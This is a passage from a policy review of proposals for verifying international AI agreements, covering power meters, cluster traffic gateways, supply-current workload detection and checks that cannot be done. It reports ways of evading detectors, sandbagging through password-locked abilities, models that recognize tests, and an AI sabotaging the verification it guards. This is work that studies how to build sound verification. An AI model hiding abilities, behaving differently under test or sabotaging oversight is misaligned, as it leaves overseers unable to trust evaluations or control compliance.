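Part of the disagreement comes from how the authors classify devices. Ansari treats the guarantee processor as on-chip metering and reports that making it physically secure could take several years. Baker and colleagues list the same family of designs, known as FlexHEG, under off-chip network taps. Someone comparing only the labels could conclude that on-chip features take years and off-chip devices take months, even though this device appears under both. A simple power sensor is much easier to build than a sealed computer that has to withstand attack by a government.

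Ansari and Harack and colleagues also make different assumptions about chip makers. Ansari sees the small number of manufacturers mainly as leverage, since the governments that control them could require new features. Harack and colleagues see the manufacturers as a reason for distrust, because China would have to believe that NVIDIA had not hidden anything in its chips, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei. Inspectors can't verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, and watching its production would require access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets. Off-chip devices can use older manufacturing technology, so two states could make them together.

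Moving the checks off the chip doesn't remove this problem entirely. A Verifier that re-runs a declared job may want to use the same kind of chip as the Prover, and that chip could contain a hidden flaw. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the code to run on the Verifier's own hardware and comparing the results. The Verifier could also emulate the chip in software, but one of their interviewees estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

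### Recording a cluster's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a gateway meant to record all data entering and leaving a cluster without relying on processors that both sides have to trust. The gateway standardizes each packet's technical labels and timing so that they can't carry a hidden message. As in the Oxford design, the Verifier receives only hashes and can later have them checked against the Prover's data in a secure facility.

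Each side supplies some of the gateway's parts and watches the other side's parts through optical splitters, which passively copy the light in a fiber. The Prover can therefore confirm that only hashes reach the Verifier, and the Verifier can confirm that nobody altered them. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs, so neither can choose the result.

The Verifier needs to check only a small sample. If the Prover has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however much traffic there is. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which supports the estimate of months only for a demonstration.

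The paper reports no accuracy or error rates because nobody had built the device. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,600 times slower than a typical 100-gigabit link at the edge of a data center. The paper cites existing network equipment that runs at full speed.

They also estimate that a cheater could send out at most about 40 megabits per second unnoticed from a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. Better methods for repeating AI computations exactly could greatly reduce this rate. The gateway makes it harder to get the results of forbidden work out of the cluster, but only if inspectors have ruled out every other connection. It doesn't detect the work itself.

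### What a power meter can rule out

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work could still take place given a power reading. Mauricio Baker is also the lead author of the six-layer framework, so the paper partly tests his own proposal. The study assumes that the declared work ran and that nobody can tamper with the meter.

The total energy a chip uses is the sum of three parts: the declared work, any hidden work, and overhead such as idling and cooling. A Verifier sees only the total. The same number of operations can take more or less energy, so the Verifier has to accept any total that an honest job could have produced. If the declared job used less, the difference could have powered hidden work. This gives an upper limit:

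hidden work ≤ (declared work × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

On an NVIDIA A100, a data-center chip from 2020, a declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, a difference of 1.09, and the least energy-intensive hidden operation used about 0.51. If declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity, that difference leaves room for hidden work equal to 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51, or 0.90 of the chip's capacity. The overhead adds another 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The total can exceed 1 because a chip performs more operations per second in some number formats than in others.

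This worst case assumes that every uncertainty favors the cheater at once, which may be impossible. In a direct test, the researchers matched the energy use of an honest run while doing hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity. The true maximum on this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, so a power meter alone rules out very little.

Other checks help, but some don't exist yet. Each row in the table keeps the conditions above it, except that the third replaces the unknown clock speed with a known one.

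| What the Verifier also knows or assumes | Most hidden work possible, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy used in a re-run of the declared work, but not the chip's clock speed | About 1 |
| The energy used in a re-run and the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
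| The chip was busy throughout, which narrows the range of overhead | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work barely helps unless the Verifier also knows how fast the chip was running. Kimpson and colleagues write that no method for measuring that speed is ready, though an antenna beside the rack might work. The last two rows also depend on assumptions about the cheater, which a Verifier might not be able to justify.

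Nobody has shown that the same shares would apply to a site with 10,000 H100s. If they did, the site could perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days at peak speed, and a share of 0.34 would leave room for 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or nearly three forbidden runs of 10<sup>25</sup>. A share of 0.059 would leave room for about half of one such run, which is still five times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty.

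The researchers took their main measurements on single A100s, and the key values agreed to within 2% to 3% on three others. They read the energy from the chip's own counter, which a Verifier couldn't trust in practice. An external meter would also record cooling and power conversion, which would widen the range of overhead. They don't offer a version of the limit for a whole data center, because a Prover could choose how to spread its work across the chips.

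### Recognizing declared work

In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a chip's physical signature can confirm its declared work, an approach Scher and Thiergart had proposed. The experiment used one NVIDIA H200 chip, a probe clamped around a power cable, and a small language model with 168 million parameters. It produced 23.4 hours of recordings across 62 runs.

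A detection program was given examples of declared work, which here meant idling, reading prompts and generating text, but none of training. It then checked electrical current in five-second stretches and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches did not resemble the declared work.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Stretches of training flagged, including five ways of hiding it | At least 99.9% |
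| Hidden training episodes detected on a separate test day | 188 of 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds |
| Stretches of declared work wrongly flagged on the test day | 0.6% when generating text, 0.1% when idle |
| False alarms on the test day | 1 in 8.8 hours |

The low false-alarm rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The chip generated text for only 0.475 of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. There were no alarms, but the time spent generating text was so short that the true rate during it could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even at one alarm per 8.8 hours, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a Verifier would need a way to combine readings from many chips.

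The 188 episodes also used only one of the five ways of hiding training, and none of the five adapted to the detector. Kimpson reports that two earlier classifiers, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy. Their detection rates fell as low as 48% and 43% against some evasion attempts that were not in their training data. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection to at least 98% by adding another test.

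The method depends on a good recording of the declared work. When a recording left out all idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so a Verifier would notice the mistake. With another kind of faulty recording, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms. Kimpson recommends that the Verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and regularly test the monitor with known training.

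An alarm means only that the chip ran something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. This is the right behavior for a compute accounting scheme, since the Prover is supposed to declare everything large, but inspectors would still have to find out what the chip had run.

### What the results support

The measurements best fit the cautious ranking by Baker and colleagues, who expected off-chip sensors to be imprecise and all the technical layers to be open to circumvention until much more research was done. Kimpson and colleagues also show why the sensor layer includes re-runs, but combining sensors with re-runs requires a reliable reading of clock speed, which isn't available yet.

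The November experiment gives Harack and colleagues some support on speed, because its probe was a simple device that needed no change to the chip. But neither experiment tested their main design, which relies on commitments to the actual data rather than on power use.

Ansari was right that power readings need supplementary signals, and the November experiment now supplies a false-alarm rate, at least for a single chip.

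These results suggest that off-chip devices can't stand entirely alone, because someone has to witness the recordings, secure the probes and look for connections that bypass the gateway. They don't show that devices are better than people, because nobody in the experiments had a chance to report a violation.

Several tests would help settle the dispute:

- An external meter on many chips at once, in a data center with normal cooling and customer traffic. The closest result so far is a simulation of data-center power use that Kimpson cites.
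- A cheater who knows how the detector works and can adapt to it.
- A sensor that reads clock speed from outside the chip, and re-runs on hardware from a different manufacturer.
- A working gateway that independent security specialists try to defeat.
- On-chip meters under physical attack by a well-funded laboratory.

A comparable test for whistleblowers and interviews would be to stage a violation and count how many employees reported it or revealed it in interviews. Companies could run this test with ordinary staff, but the results would be weak evidence of how a small team chosen by a government for its loyalty would behave.

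## What none of the schemes can check

The hardware mechanisms that Ansari most wants developed, such as compute meters in chips, would help a Verifier learn or limit what known chips are doing. They would do very little to detect or prevent one engineer explaining a training method to another, or a change to a drone's software the day after an inspection.

These gaps have three causes. Authors leave some targets out by choice, usually because checking them would cost too much or intrude too far on private life. Other targets appear in a scheme, but nobody has a method of checking them that works against a party determined to cheat. Some checks are technically possible, but states would probably refuse them. The table groups six gaps by the first obstacle a Verifier would meet, although several have more than one cause.

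| What escapes | Main cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale computing and consumer hardware | Left out by choice | Size limits range from 16 H100s to thousands of chips |
| Copied weights run on a few chips | Left out by choice | Running a model can take too few chips to reach those limits |
| Whether a model has a dangerous ability | No working method | Tests can't rule an ability out |
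| Models trained on another model's outputs | No working method | Proof would require tracing where all the data came from |
| Algorithms and research know-how | No working method | Checks on code can reveal secrets, and ideas leave few traces |
| Mobile devices and weapons | States would refuse | Inspections could expose a weapon's weaknesses |

### Left out by choice

The framework from Baker and colleagues aims to verify only large uses of computing power, meaning thousands of chips over several months, and this minimum applies even to parts of a large training run. It could therefore verify a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it. If a rule banned certain virus data, the banned files might be a tiny fraction of the total, and training on them could fall below the minimum. Harack and colleagues want rules that can apply to every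 byte, which would cover those files at declared sites if the recording hardware works as planned.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers much smaller clusters, including any with more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in mid-2025). They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. They expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, yet think the limit might have to fall to eight.

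Even this limit does not cover ordinary computers. A high-end gaming card has about a third of an H100's computing power, so about 48 cards match 16 H100s. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a job that needs 48 cards will need only one about three and a half years later, unless the card's smaller memory prevents it.

Scher and Thiergart point out that people already pool ordinary hardware to mine cryptocurrency. If gaming cards could be pooled for a large training run, monitoring them would raise serious privacy problems. Scher and Thiergart expect informants or intelligence agencies to notice a very large pool, but that wouldn't help detect a few dozen cards in a basement.

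Similarly, none of the schemes can check for copied weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

### Included without a working method

Many proposed agreements depend on testing whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon. A test can show that the model has the ability. If the model fails, the result shows only that these testers didn't bring the ability out with these questions. Users often discover new abilities for months after a model's release, so Harack and colleagues treat test results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

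A Prover can also hide a model's ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, it might train a model to answer questions about viruses badly unless they contain a secret password. The Verifier doesn't know the password, so the model looks harmless. Testers can try to bring out hidden abilities with some extra training, but this may fail if the password lock leaves no trace of the ability for that training to build on.

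Harack and colleagues are unsure whether even skilled people with full access would find such a lock. Finding it might require running the Prover's training code on clean data to see whether it produces suspiciously better models. A Prover could also submit several modest models that each pass, then combine them into a stronger system.

Models that recognize tests make this harder. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) writes that the field lacks evaluation techniques that remain reliable as models become more aware of being tested, and cites Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview among the evidence. Scher also considers it infeasible at present to establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. A test can therefore give inspectors a reason to investigate but can't prove compliance.

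Scher still thinks tests could be useful under an agreement that freezes both computing power and research, because a sudden jump in scores would be a sign that someone had broken the rules. But researchers can't reliably predict how a given amount of computing power, data and research will change a model's abilities, so the Verifier would have no firm baseline.

Harmful behavior can also be rare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played military or foreign-policy decision-makers. Most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. If a model did so once in 1,000 simulations, a Verifier would have about a 10% chance of seeing it in 100 simulations and would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

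The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable measurement for AI. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its inner workings, has not yet produced evidence that AI experts would universally accept.

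An agreement could avoid relying on tests by capping models below the smallest size that seems dangerous, as Harack and colleagues suggest. But this would again use computing power as a proxy for danger, and that proxy becomes less reliable every year as algorithms improve.

Training on a stronger model's outputs weakens the proxy further, because a developer can get a very capable model with standard code and an ordinary amount of computing power. To prove that its data didn't come from another model, a Prover would have to trace the data's origin. That might require someone to track all large models' output, which Harack and colleagues call probably infeasible. They think it may be more practical to assume that developers will use the technique and to adjust the rules for it. Scher suggests checking training data with programs that detect AI-written text. Even if these programs worked,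 they would also flag the model-written text used in much legitimate training.

Algorithms pose a different problem, because checking them can expose trade secrets. Suppose a Verifier wants to know whether a lab's code uses a banned training method. A program could search the code and answer yes or no, but the answers to many such searches would reveal how the lab trains its models. The lab would therefore want to read the program first, but it could then rewrite its code to pass.

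Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to go back and forth over this, with no clear end. One of their ideas is to register a hash of each algorithm and require labs to publish the code after a few years. A lab would know that outsiders would eventually read its code. Registration still wouldn't cover a method that exists only in a researcher's head.

### Checkable but refused

Inspectors could probably check some claims about weapons. Mittelsteadt's inspections would test the claim that no AI can fire the weapon. A state could also show that the onboard chip, memory or power supply is too weak for full autonomy. Harack and colleagues consider both checks technically possible. But nearly any detail of a weapon's design can help an enemy counter it, so it is unclear whether states would tolerate the inspections.

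No working method can verify rules about how the AI in a weapon behaves, either. A state would have to prove that a particular model follows the rules and that the same model is inside the weapon. Harack and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that developing the hardware for this might take several years of focused work, if it is feasible at all.

The weapon could enforce simple rules itself. Consumer GPS receivers already have to shut down above certain speeds or altitudes, so that nobody can use them to guide missiles. But an army is unlikely to accept a weapon that might switch itself off in combat.

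Another proposal is for weapons to log what they do, so that a neutral party can examine the records later, perhaps years after a war. This needs no speculative technology. But human examiners would learn about the army's operations and equipment, and nobody knows how to make a computer in their place apply the laws of war to the records.

### A training method that needs a tenth of the compute

Suppose an agreement is in force and a lab discovers a training method that reaches a given capability with a tenth of the computing power. One of its researchers explains the method to a team in another country.

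Most schemes have nothing to detect at this point, because no chip has moved and nobody has trained a model. The draft treaty restricts research as well as chips, so passing on the method could itself be a violation, but someone would have to report the conversation for anyone to detect it. It would be close to impossible for a state to prove compliance, because it would have to show that its researchers had not told anyone the method.

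The method is easier to detect when the team trains a model. If the team uses a monitored data center, inspectors under the draft treaty would read the code in advance and notice a technique that isn't on the approved list. Baker and colleagues' check on properties and the Oxford design could also reveal the method in a large run, provided the agreement has a rule about methods. If the agreement has only a FLOP limit, the run may pass because it uses fewer FLOP.

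A small hidden site is harder to check. The draft treaty caps training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which by its figures would take 16 H100s two years. With the new method, the same chips could match the result of such a run with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, in about 73 days. The run would still be illegal without approval, but the cluster is small enough that nobody has to declare it.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a policy stops being effective the "enforcement breaking point". A better training method can push an agreement past that point even if every chip stays where its owner declared it.

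### Stolen weights on 64 chips

In the next case, a thief copies a frontier model's weights and runs the model on 64 H100s, too few to detect with satellites or power records.

A Verifier's best chance is to notice the theft of a model as it happens, either at the guarded data centers that Scher and Thiergart propose or at the digital perimeter in the Oxford design. Neither method can show where the copy went after it left.

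Baker and colleagues describe one possible exception. On-chip features or network taps might let a Verifier confirm that the weights are always encrypted and that only chips with suitable security can decrypt them. The stolen file would then be useless on the thief's chips. They expect their other layers to be unreliable here, because the operation needs few people and its computing could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

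Wasil and colleagues don't cover inference, and Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme applies only if the agreement sets its threshold at 64 chips or fewer. The draft treaty prohibits an undeclared cluster of 64 H100s, whatever it is running. But inspectors would have to find it, which Scher and colleagues expect to be difficult for clusters in this range.

The thief might be less likely to be caught in a declared facility than in an undeclared one. The draft treaty permits inference on existing models and its checks mainly target forbidden training, so running the stolen model could pass for an ordinary service. Scher later suggested limiting chips to a list of approved models. That would require proof of which model a chip is running, which is difficult with today's proprietary systems. The closest precedent is copy protection for digital media, which has a poor record.

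### A drone with new software

The last case is a military drone that finds targets but needs a person to approve each shot. A software update removes that step. The drone looks exactly as it did before, and the update may have taken very little computing power.

Five of the six schemes in the layer-by-layer comparison don't cover weapons. Mittelsteadt's inspections and those that Harack and colleagues describe come closest, but their results depend on what inspectors examine. If inspectors read the software, a later update may make their findings out of date, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem.

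If the inspectors instead confirmed that the onboard AI had no physical access to the firing mechanism, new software alone couldn't give it that access. A remote AI could still send the order to fire in place of the human operator. But the drone would then need a constant connection, which an enemy might jam, so the restriction would still limit its range and autonomy.

A speculative device could fingerprint the model loaded on the drone. Inspectors would then notice a change at their next visit, or perhaps from the drone's wreckage. But armies update software often, and each permitted update would need another check. Hardware that permanently tied one model to one drone would block permitted updates to the model as well as forbidden ones.

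None of these methods would alert a Verifier when the army installs the update. A repeat inspection, an informant or a captured drone might reveal it later.

### Banning some research

The draft treaty's answer to better training methods is to ban some research. It would prohibit work that brings superintelligence closer and work that would make verification harder. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for this one:

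- Steady algorithmic progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous.
- Progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress.
- An approach other than deep learning might need far less computing power from the start.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying the ban, though five of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, aren't verification in the usual sense. One of the most useful is to review all training on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret project may develop a method on a few hidden chips but need a large cluster to get the full benefit. If it uses a monitored cluster, the review could reveal the method.

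The evidence suggests that experiments too small to be monitored can produce useful algorithmic innovations. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to push the frontier would still need bigger, more visible tests.

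A ban could also work by discouraging people from doing frontier research. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold gain in efficiency would take at least 21 years instead of about two. But Scher calls the guess speculative, and progress might slow less than effort falls.

Automation could undermine the ban too. Intelligence agencies have a limited group to watch while research depends on perhaps tens of thousands of experts, but once AI systems can do the research, a hidden project needs only chips. Scher also leaves open which research to ban, and inspectors can't search code for violations until someone defines what counts as one.

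### Informants, security and slower progress

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective at finding secret projects. One precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Similar rewards might expose a hidden research team. They would probably help less with stolen weights, which a few people can run, or with a training method that only two people have discussed.

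Scher and Thiergart write that strong security for model weights may be "the only chance to monitor inference", because a Verifier needs to know about every copy. But security that can stop the most capable states could take many years to develop. It has to be in place before the first theft, and it can't recall weights that are already public. It also doesn't stop a rival from collecting a model's answers and training another model on them.

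Besides limits on making and buying chips, Baker and colleagues suggest that states could gain time by restricting compute-intensive experiments on algorithms. Such a restriction would miss innovations that need only a few chips, but it might delay those that researchers have to test at scale.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models why such delays matter. If two rivals pause frontier AI while computing power keeps growing, a secret project needs less time each year to reach the paused frontier, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain cooperation through month 18.9. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to month 25.5, and halving the monitoring cost extends it to month 31.8.

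The exact number of months depends on the example's assumptions. But better algorithms should have a similar effect, since an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computing power helps a secret project about as much as having ten times as many chips.

### When AI attacks the checks

More capable AI could also break checks that work today. Scher and Thiergart cite a security study whose strongest attacker was a state operation with a capacity comparable to 1,000 people and a budget of up to $1 billion. With AI systems as capable as human experts, they write, such an operation might have a capacity closer to that of 100,000 experts. These systems might find flaws in tamper-proof devices or break the cryptography that protects commitments. Superintelligent systems might invent ways to make chips without the factories that inspectors monitor.

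AI could also help the Verifier, for example by finding hidden abilities in models. Software is fairly quick to update, but replacing devices on millions of chips could take years. An AI system used to guard the verification might sabotage it if its goals differ from those of the people who deployed it. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design methods now that would withstand superintelligent AI.

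### Gaps that protect people

Some gaps may be worth keeping. Baker and colleagues note that leaving small-scale computing alone "could be seen as a feature", because it limits government overreach. To close the gap for consumer hardware, governments would have to know what people run on their own computers. Even Scher and colleagues, who propose the strictest limits, consider such monitoring morally undesirable.

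Research restrictions raise the same concern. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secured workplaces without personal phones, and official review of papers before publication. Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Scher and colleagues reply that the risk of authoritarianism is greater without an agreement, because superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivaled power. They suggest limiting abuse through shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency. The reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect and the agreement would prevent it. It doesn't justify monitoring this intrusive for a more modest agreement, such as one that requires advance notice of large training runs.

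Privacy is also a poor defense of the gap for weapons, since the secrets there belong to armies.

If governments leave small-scale AI unmonitored, they need defenses against threats such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Baker and colleagues expect these defenses to become necessary anyway. Scher and colleagues doubt that defenses would be enough, since some attacks may be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to stop.
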